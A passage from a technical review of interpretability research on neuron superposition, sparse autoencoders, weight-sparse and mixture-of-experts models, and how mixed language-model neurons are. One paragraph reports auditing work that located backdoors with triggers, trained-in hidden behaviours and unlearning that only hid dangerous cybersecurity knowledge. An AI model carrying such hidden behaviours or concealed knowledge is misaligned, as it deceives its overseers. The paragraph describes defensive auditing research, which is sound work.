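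Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and many of the sentences where they differed really were ungrammatical. A vote by three language models on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences differed from the labels for 25% of them, and on those sentences the single latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation showed that AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop, while human ones more often ended with a space.

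But the researchers later found the same problems without SAEs. An ordinary probe's predictions also contradicted the wrong grammar labels. When they ran the probe for AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. An SAE still has a practical advantage here because it can list several patterns at once, with descriptions already available, while a probe gives only one direction.

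Marks makes a different case for SAEs. He thinks discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and that more of the value comes from controlling what a model relies on when no labelled data can isolate the unwanted concept. This happens, for instance, when every French text in the data is a recipe. A dictionary trained on other text might have separate latents for French and for recipes, and a person could read the latents' descriptions and remove the recipe latent.

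Marks and his colleagues used this approach to stop a classifier that predicts people's professions from relying on their gender, without needing examples that separated the two. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, and Marks accepts this as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought. He also says that ordinary semantic search, which finds texts with similar meanings, did well in an auditing exercise where SAEs had looked useful. A convincing test of discovery would be to hide an unfamiliar problem in a model, then give one team an SAE and another team only probes, text search and the model's own answers.

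## Training networks whose units mix less

All the methods so far start with a trained network. Researchers have also tried to change training so that concepts end up in separate units from the start. If superposition lets a network represent more concepts than it has units, preventing it should make a network of the same size perform worse. The units may also seem less mixed when the mixing has only moved to another part of the network.

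### Equal loss, different neurons

In a toy model, the way training starts can determine how mixed the neurons become without affecting the final loss. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) describes a layer of ReLU neurons trained to recover 512 sparse features that a fixed random matrix had compressed into 64 numbers. To score a neuron, the researchers activated one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses. A neuron with responses of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9. They counted a neuron as monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999.

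Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss whether training adjusted the weights in small or large steps, but larger steps produced far more monosemantic neurons. With the largest steps, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. These neurons had negative biases, which block weak interference, as in the storage toy model. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1 and let them move toward zero until the neurons began to activate. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every step size they tried.

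Roughly 64 neurons still responded to many features, and together they computed a linear correction to the output. The method also works best with more neurons than features, so it addresses avoidable mixing rather than mixing caused by a shortage of neurons.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinearity in language models. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by a share that depends on all the other inputs in the layer:

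SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

Strong inputs therefore suppress weak ones, and a feature spread over several neurons is weakened more than a feature on one neuron. The two inputs below have the same length.

| Input | After SoLU | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.79 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 1 |

The researchers examined the examples that most strongly activated each of 60 neurons from each model, without knowing which models used SoLU. They called a neuron interpretable if, within a minute or two, they could find one rule that explained at least 80% of its examples. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

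With SoLU alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, removed this loss in performance. But the rescaling also restores weak features spread across many neurons when no strong features are present. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by hand for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". Many more of the neuron's weak activations were unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it.

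Elhage and colleagues suspected that the network was passing other features through in small activations, which people would miss if they looked only at the examples that activated a unit most strongly. They later became more pessimistic about their own measure for the same reason. SoLU probably made some features clearer and hid others.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections between units. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights over roughly the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing about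 one in four to be nonzero.

A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates would use up scarce weights. The stream's coordinates therefore matter in a way they don't in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would turn a few nonzero weights into many.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. To find it, they trained an on-off switch for every neuron, attention channel, and reading from or writing to the stream, and held everything they switched off at its average value. At the same task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code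 equally well. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which mark closes the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to check.

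Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging an open-bracket signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model use too few closing brackets. The model made this error, and a correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size. Long lists also caused the error in dense models of similar ability.

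Weight sparsity reduced mixing but did not remove it. Only some units in the string circuit responded to a single concept across all the training text. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions.

### The price of sparse weights

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made circuits smaller and predictions better. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, for both training and use. This is partly because AI chips multiply large blocks of numbers at once, which wastes most of the work when nearly all the numbers are zero. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models to match the most capable models.

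A year later, Barez and colleagues still described it as a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Even the sparsest of them kept about 42 million weights, or one in 10, while Gao and colleagues' sparsest models kept one in 1,000.

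Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and an existing dense model at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single-quote character. A test on a different task had a weaker effect.

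### Small circuits can mislead

The 16-fold difference is meaningful only if the pruning method finds circuits the model really uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on simple English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit needed only about 30 nodes to get more than 95% right, compared with about 10 for choosing the correct pronoun.

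In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged" with a pronoun for the first person named, in this case "her". The examples used for pruning always included one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the gender of the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it was not relying on this shortcut, but many of the pruned circuits were wrong almost every time.

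These failures resemble that of the six subcomponents, which were enough to predict "her" only when everything else was turned off. Drori attributes the failures to the pruning method, not to sparse training, and notes that setting units to zero instead of to their average values may have made the circuits less faithful. The comparison with dense models needs to be repeated with a stricter test.

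Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by testing one weight at a time. They ablated a weight, found where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. To pass, a rule had to apply to at most half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied also had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%.

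| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models, although about a quarter of those with large effects passed.

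### Keeping eight neurons active

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) makes activations sparse, as a TopK sparse autoencoder does, but builds the constraint into the language model. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active keep their values at each token. The five-layer model was trained on short children's stories.

A language model described 100 of the neurons and used the descriptions to predict whether new passages would activate them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 67% for neurons in a dense model with the same number of neurons. The gap may be partly because rarely active units tend to be easier to describe. But the researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises.

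They then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, and the mixing returned. The signal from each sparse neuron went mainly to about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined signals from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", each of which had activated a different sparse neuron. Here compression caused mixing among features learned from real text, whereas earlier toy models used invented features. The result does not show that ordinary language models are compressed versions of sparse ones.

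The sparse model can also be used to test dictionaries, because its neurons are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder with the correct number of latents, both in total and active at once. The average cosine between a neuron's writing direction and its closest match in the dictionary was 0.47 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder. The autoencoder missed many of the true directions even though the layer's output was exactly the kind of sparse sum it is designed to decompose.

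### Sending inputs to experts

Many large language models replace each MLP layer with a mixture of experts, which consists of many smaller MLPs and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers adopted this design to save compute, but it may also reduce mixing, because features that go to different experts do not have to share neurons. In toy models with synthetic data, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that mixtures of experts had more monosemantic representations than dense networks with comparable loss.

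In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained probes to detect 58 concepts in 12 language models, using between one and 64 neurons. If one neuron detects a concept about as well as many do, the concept is probably not spread across several neurons. Single neurons often came close to the best possible score in the mixture-of-experts models but not in the dense ones. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B. Models that used a smaller share of their experts per token also tended to score higher.

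The test favours experts in two ways. The researchers took the best result from any expert in any layer, and they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. Suppose a neuron would respond to both closing brackets and Korean text, but the router never sends Korean text to its expert. The neuron would look like a clean bracket detector, and in use it would be one, but partly because the router kept Korean text away from it. A neuron in a dense network receives every token, so it has to distinguish brackets from all other text.

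In effect, the router sorts inputs into groups, and the neurons of the chosen experts add their contributions within each group. Herbst and colleagues therefore recommend studying whole experts. They described hundreds of experts and found that these specialise in narrow operations rather than broad subjects, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Korznikov and colleagues, citing other work from 2026, still regard the units in these models as polysemantic.

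### Does separation make networks more robust?

*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) argues that monosemantic representations also work better when data is noisy or scarce. In one experiment, a linear classifier learned to recognise 100 kinds of image from labels with a noise rate of 95%. More monosemantic representations improved its accuracy, as did a loss function designed for noisy labels. One plausible reason is that a classifier has less opportunity to fit the wrong labels when it can rely on a few relevant units.

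Later results from language models do not support a general advantage. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, sparse autoencoder latents gave no advantage over the original activations when labels were wrong or examples were scarce. These tests are only indirect evidence against one, because the latents came from a dictionary added after training and may have lost information. The bracket-counting circuit also shows that a readable mechanism can be fragile, since it failed on a long list.

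### Readable units at a fixed size

Researchers disagree about whether monosemanticity lowers performance. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls the question unsettled, citing one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with the model's capacity.

The answer depends partly on what counts as size. If the number of neurons is fixed, giving one feature a neuron to itself leaves less capacity for the rest. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match a dense model with 1,024. If the number of active neurons matters more, the cost looks smaller. They trained 35 models and fitted the loss as

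loss ≈ 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the layer's width relative to the residual stream and K is the number of neurons active at once. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. The formula comes from very small models, so it may not hold for large ones.

Extra width is practical only if the hardware can skip the inactive parts. Hardware can easily skip whole experts, but not weights scattered through a matrix. Some networks may also mix concepts more than their size requires. Jermyn and colleagues found that networks whose units each encode one concept can have the same loss as networks with mixed units, and Cammarata reports that better architecture made InceptionV1's last layer readable without making the network larger. In such cases, a change in training could separate concepts without hurting performance, as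 long as the network has enough neurons for the features it needs.

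## How mixed the neurons of current language models are

Sparse training and extra width are worthwhile only if the neurons of ordinary networks are badly mixed, and estimates of how mixed they are have changed a great deal. OpenAI's 2023 project on automatic neuron descriptions found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, estimated in October 2026 that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main function. The models and tools improved between the two estimates, but the definition of a mixed neuron also changed.

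### What counts as one job

In most recent language models, an MLP neuron takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(gate reading) × up reading

The SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. With a gate reading of 3, an up reading of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an up reading of −2 gives about −5.7. With a gate reading of −3, the gate is almost closed, and both activations shrink to within 0.3 of zero. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the stream, so a positive activation adds the vector and a negative one subtracts it.

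A neuron's two poles can respond to different inputs. A neuron that detected French at one pole and car parts at the other would have one main function at each pole, but it would be mixed by the usual definition. If 90% of poles have one main function and a neuron's two poles are independent, 81% of neurons have one main function at each pole, and those two functions may still be unrelated.

The count also depends on whether weak activations are included. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations fall on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Someone who looked only at the top examples would see one ship, but the whole range could be read as either a broad theme or a mixture. Cammarata finds that weak activations mostly fall on related things. This need not hold everywhere, since Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script was weakly active mostly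 on other text.

A third choice is whether to describe a neuron by what makes it fire or by what it adds to the output. The Titanic neuron also fired on text that seemed unrelated, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Similarly, the automatic description of the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found covers only when it activates and does not mention "John".

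How mixed a neuron looks also depends on the choice of texts. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours, compared neurons in Gemma-2-2B across nearly identical prompts. Neurons that looked mixed on any single prompt showed a clearer structure across several. This is weak evidence that part of the apparent mixing comes from looking at one text at a time.

### Two senses of the same word

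A neuron that responds to every sense of an ambiguous word can look mixed. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much such cases inflate the usual scores for mixing. They took 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, from texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They compared the MLP activations at the chosen word in pairs of sentences. This table gives invented overlaps for pairs whose first sentence uses "plant" to mean a factory.

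| Word in the second sentence | Shares the word | Shares the meaning | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "plant", a factory | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| "plant", a shrub | Yes | No | 0.4 |
| "factory" | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| "music" | No | No | 0.1 |

Their lexical ratio compares the two middle rows with the full range:

lexical ratio = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

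Here it is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A positive ratio means that a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning.

The ratio was positive in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

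Much of this may come straight from the input. GPT-2's word embeddings, which are the input to the first layer, already have a ratio of 0.71. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the ratio is slightly higher in the first layer and below 0.71 in every later layer. This may be because the network represents the word at first and gradually comes to represent the meaning.

Correcting for neurons that reliably detect one word seems to reduce the number of mixed neurons only modestly. Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a neuron flagged as mixed shared a word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores, only 6.5% to 10.4% of GPT-2's flagged neurons were no longer flagged, a range they call a conservative lower bound.

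Sparse autoencoders do not remove the problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words failed to distinguish the two senses, and a dictionary four times as large did hardly any better. The study's main example is less convincing, because the latent responds to 232 different ambiguous words and is active on nearly half of all inputs, so it cannot be detecting the form of one particular word.

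In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the neurons in each layer separate the senses. Ablating the neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity on sentences with that sense by 0.55 or 2.62, depending on the sense, and changed it by only 0.1 on sentences with the other. Other neurons also carry information about the sense. A probe identified the sense 91% of the time from the selective neurons and 69% of the time from the same number of random neurons.

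### The revised count

In Cammarata's full estimate for Qwen3-32B, poles with a single main job often have minor, closely related jobs too. About 7% of poles do two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In small sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

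These audits are preliminary, and Cammarata is cautious about his own number. He says he kept one in the essay because early readers felt lost without it, and that it depends on the layer and on what counts as a single concept, such as whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. He attributes the offshoots to recursive generalization, in which a neuron that responds to one concept comes to respond to neighbouring concepts too.

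The two counts therefore don't measure how much cleaner the networks have become. The 2023 figure depended on how well language models of the time could describe a neuron, so a clean neuron could score low because its description was poor. A person rated the neurons in Bricken and colleagues' study, and the median rating was 0, but their model had only one layer and 512 neurons. Scoring Qwen3-32B with the 2023 method, or auditing the older models with the new method, would separate the change in networks from the change in standards.

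There are reasons to expect some real change. Cammarata credits network design improvements made for other purposes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that gated neurons may let a layer hold more features while keeping most neurons inactive. Mixture-of-experts models also use only a few of their experts on each token. Neither Cammarata nor the 2026 paper offers a direct test, such as training two language models that differ only in whether their neurons have gates.

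### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Researchers who traced circuits usually compared SAE latents with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. A nonlinearity acts separately on each neuron one step earlier, but not on each of these coordinates.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The score is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verb forms. The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns to rank the units by importance. They then kept the top-ranked units, set all the others to their average values, and calculated

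faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (full model's score − score with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. Suppose the full model scores 5, the empty one scores 1 and the circuit scores 4.6. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula after removing the circuit and keeping everything else. If the score is then 1.2, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

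Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits built from the coordinates of the layer's output. The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents until the researchers changed the method for ranking units. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's importance by moving its activation in small steps from one value to another, but the estimate is noisy in deep networks. The replacement, RelP, holds the nonlinear parts of the network at their values on the current input, so that a single backward pass gives each unit's share of the score. The final tests always used the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb.

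This is strong evidence that neurons are a practical unit for tracing circuits, and they also avoid the unexplained remainder that SAEs leave. But tracing the connections between neurons is much less practical, because reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons.

They also traced how a chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for that question had 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's first choice as expected, but changing the group for the concept "state" did not.

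Arora and colleagues also tested one neuron from the capital group on 50 such questions. Changing only its activation switched the model's answer from the capital to the state in most cases, as if the model had stopped after the first step of the reasoning. But they chose the 23 neurons partly for their readability, so the example doesn't show how readable the other 234 are. They also say that a full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

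### Strong activations in a mixture of experts

A circuit for one grammatical choice can be small even if the model as a whole uses most of its neurons, so Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire measured the loss on general text. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. They did not change the shared expert, which processes every token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

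They found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The weak activations in between may still carry information, because the loss is an average and a concept that appears once in a million tokens barely affects it. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that their SoLU networks passed extra features through small activations, which this kind of test could miss.

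Tigges and colleagues then asked whether a neuron's strong activations have one explanation or several. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, and called the result a subcircuit. They grouped similar subcircuits into modes, much as PURE sorted images by the contributions that activated a neuron. Two texts with no obvious similarity can belong to the same mode if the network processes them similarly.

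Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but report that these have few modes. As with other grouping methods, the number of modes presumably depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to share one.

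AI agents wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a language model given only a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because most random text is unrelated to any given neuron.

In simulation, which is harder, a language model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with the predictions. On average, this undid 73% of the loss increase that the best possible simulation of this kind could undo. For example, if ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.08 of that, 73% corresponds to undoing about 0.058. The figure applies only to strong activations, where the descriptions are most precise.

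In the third test, new text written using the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Vague or accidental descriptions would be unlikely to produce such text. The result shows that the described concept is enough to activate a neuron, but an unrelated concept could also activate it.

### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, focused on the neuron's output side, the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. They read these vectors with a tool called the J-lens. Elie's *J-space, open models* explains the basic measurement, which is to nudge the residual stream at some layer, record how the final layer changes, and average the response over many positions and prompts. The resulting matrix translates any vector at that layer into the tokens it tends to make more or less likely.

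In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is evidence against the kind of mixing found in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's toy network, where each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 features, so every activation pushed the outputs of all those features a little. If language models worked that way, we would expect many output vectors to combine unrelated concepts. However, a lens that shows only the most affected tokens could miss many faint contributions.

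Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers had worried that each layer uses its own format, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap partly agree with a third objection, that facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

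A vector's meaning can change with its strength and with the other vectors added to it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found two vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards a third, unrelated one. He trained these vectors to behave this way, so ordinary neurons may rarely do so. The J-lens would be a poor tool for checking this in neurons, because it averages responses to small changes and would miss a change of meaning at high strength.

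### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

If neurons are readable, researchers should be able to use them without training a dictionary or collecting labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this on open-weight models. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons based on their top passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings.

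The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents also did worse than linear probes when labels were available. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well for steering as trained methods did. A neuron will probably be better at either detection or steering, since the inputs that activate it and the words it promotes can differ, as they do for the "John" neuron.

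Researchers can also compare a model's neurons one by one before and after fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap used this to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that had been trained into several test models. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Others had become broadly harmful after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

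The *Neuron Persona Library* shows how strong the effect of one neuron can be. It pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

These pushes start at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream and drop to as little as half that length if the reply makes no sense. A single neuron probably almost never contributes that much in normal use, and Hewitt's experiment is a reason not to assume that a vector means the same thing at every strength. The library also uses only one question, and about a third of the strongly pushed replies change when the model processes them in a different batch. The clear personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 reappearing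 in repeated runs. The library is therefore better evidence that individual output vectors can produce coherent effects than of what the neurons normally do.

### Scale, routers and unusual text

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model. In a reply published 18 days later, inneratom-ai measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai measured the minimum number of the strongest neurons one must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

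In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed on each token rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
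|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Which trend matters depends on the purpose. For explaining a whole prediction, 286,000 neurons are worse than 14,000, whatever share of the model they make up. But neither number is much evidence of whether a typical neuron is mixed, because a larger model may use more neurons that each serve one function.

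The reply also shows that the 92.2% figure depends on leaving out the shared expert. With it included, Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons in their model. If all the active neurons are ranked together instead, 12% are enough to stay within the same loss limit. That is still well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma, so this model does seem unusually sparse.

The router may account for part of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models. In the study by inneratom-ai, an expert's neurons activated most strongly on few distinct tokens, but only when the researchers counted just the tokens routed to that expert. When they sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, the neurons in two models looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. The researchers did not run this check on the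 model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may not apply there.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different doubt, about the texts. One purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected, which is likely to occur on unusual inputs. The post proposes testing neuron descriptions on nonsense text, jailbreaks, system prompts, strings known to make models behave oddly, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. It also suggests a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

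The doubt is fair, although the text that Tigges and colleagues wrote to activate neurons was also new to the model. That text tests whether a neuron fires strongly when its description predicts it will, while the proposed inputs would test whether it also fires when the description gives no reason to expect it.

### Which claims conflict

Most of these findings could be true even if many neurons were mixed, because they measure something else.

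| Finding | What it measures | How a neuron could still be mixed |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 neurons control verb agreement | One choice between two words | Its other concepts are absent from the test sentences |
| The strongest 7.8% of expert activations nearly suffice | How many neurons matter on one token | It fires rarely, but for several reasons |
| Descriptions predict activity with 95% accuracy | Strong activations against random text | The description lists several concepts |
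| Two unrelated concepts in 1% of cases or fewer | What a neuron adds on one occasion | Unrelated inputs produce the same output |
| 90% of poles have one main job | Meaning over many inputs | Its two poles differ, or its weak activations do |
| Most neurons have one dominant mode | Role over many inputs | Its other modes are rare or weak |

Only the last two rows, both from Goodfire, directly concern the original question of whether one neuron responds to unrelated things. The reply by inneratom-ai does not address them. In it, inneratom-ai accepts the sparsity measured in one model but disputes how far that result generalises.

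A circuit of 100 neurons is also consistent with a requirement of 286,000 per token. The 100 neurons are for one contrast, with every other neuron kept at its average value, while the 286,000 are for the full prediction, with every other neuron set to zero.

Researchers still disagree about what neurons are like in general. Turner and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that neurons are polysemantic and that each activation contributes to several features of the computation, depending on the context. Shone and Dunlap's samples contradict this if the claim is meant to cover current models. However, Turner and colleagues made the claim as background to a study of connections, and their own model had only 1,024 neurons. Neurons in small models may be more mixed because there is less room, as the storage explanation predicts.

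Linsefors expects the overlap to be in the residual stream, which would reconcile clean neurons with the evidence for superposition. Overlap is far more necessary there because the stream can be much smaller than the number of neurons that share it. In Turner and colleagues' tiny model, 1,024 neurons share a stream of only 256 numbers. Linsefors limits her claim to well-trained networks near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity would not need to compress anything.

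She also points out that VPD, which divides a network's weights into removable components, used fewer components for the MLP layers than there were neurons. If each component is one mechanism, there were enough neurons for each mechanism to have its own, but that doesn't mean each one did. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists features that don't align with the neuron axes as one case of mixing without superposition. VPD may also have combined several mechanisms in one component.

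If Linsefors is right, the residual stream still mixes concepts that a dictionary trained on it could separate, including where the neurons are not mixed and a dictionary trained on them would have nothing to separate. Even if each neuron encoded only one concept, interference weights could still create spurious connections between neurons through the stream.

The 90% estimate most needs an independent test, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of it. The study will need a baseline, because several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people and found "activity" that seemed to predict emotions, because they had not corrected for the number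 of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

For neurons, that would mean labelling equal numbers of trained neurons, random directions and neurons from an untrained copy of the model, without telling the labellers which are which. The weakest activation that counts would also have to be set beforehand, along with whether to score each pole of a neuron separately or the neuron as a whole. Otherwise, a neuron that responds to the Titanic, other voyages and steam engines could be classed as clean in one study and mixed in another.
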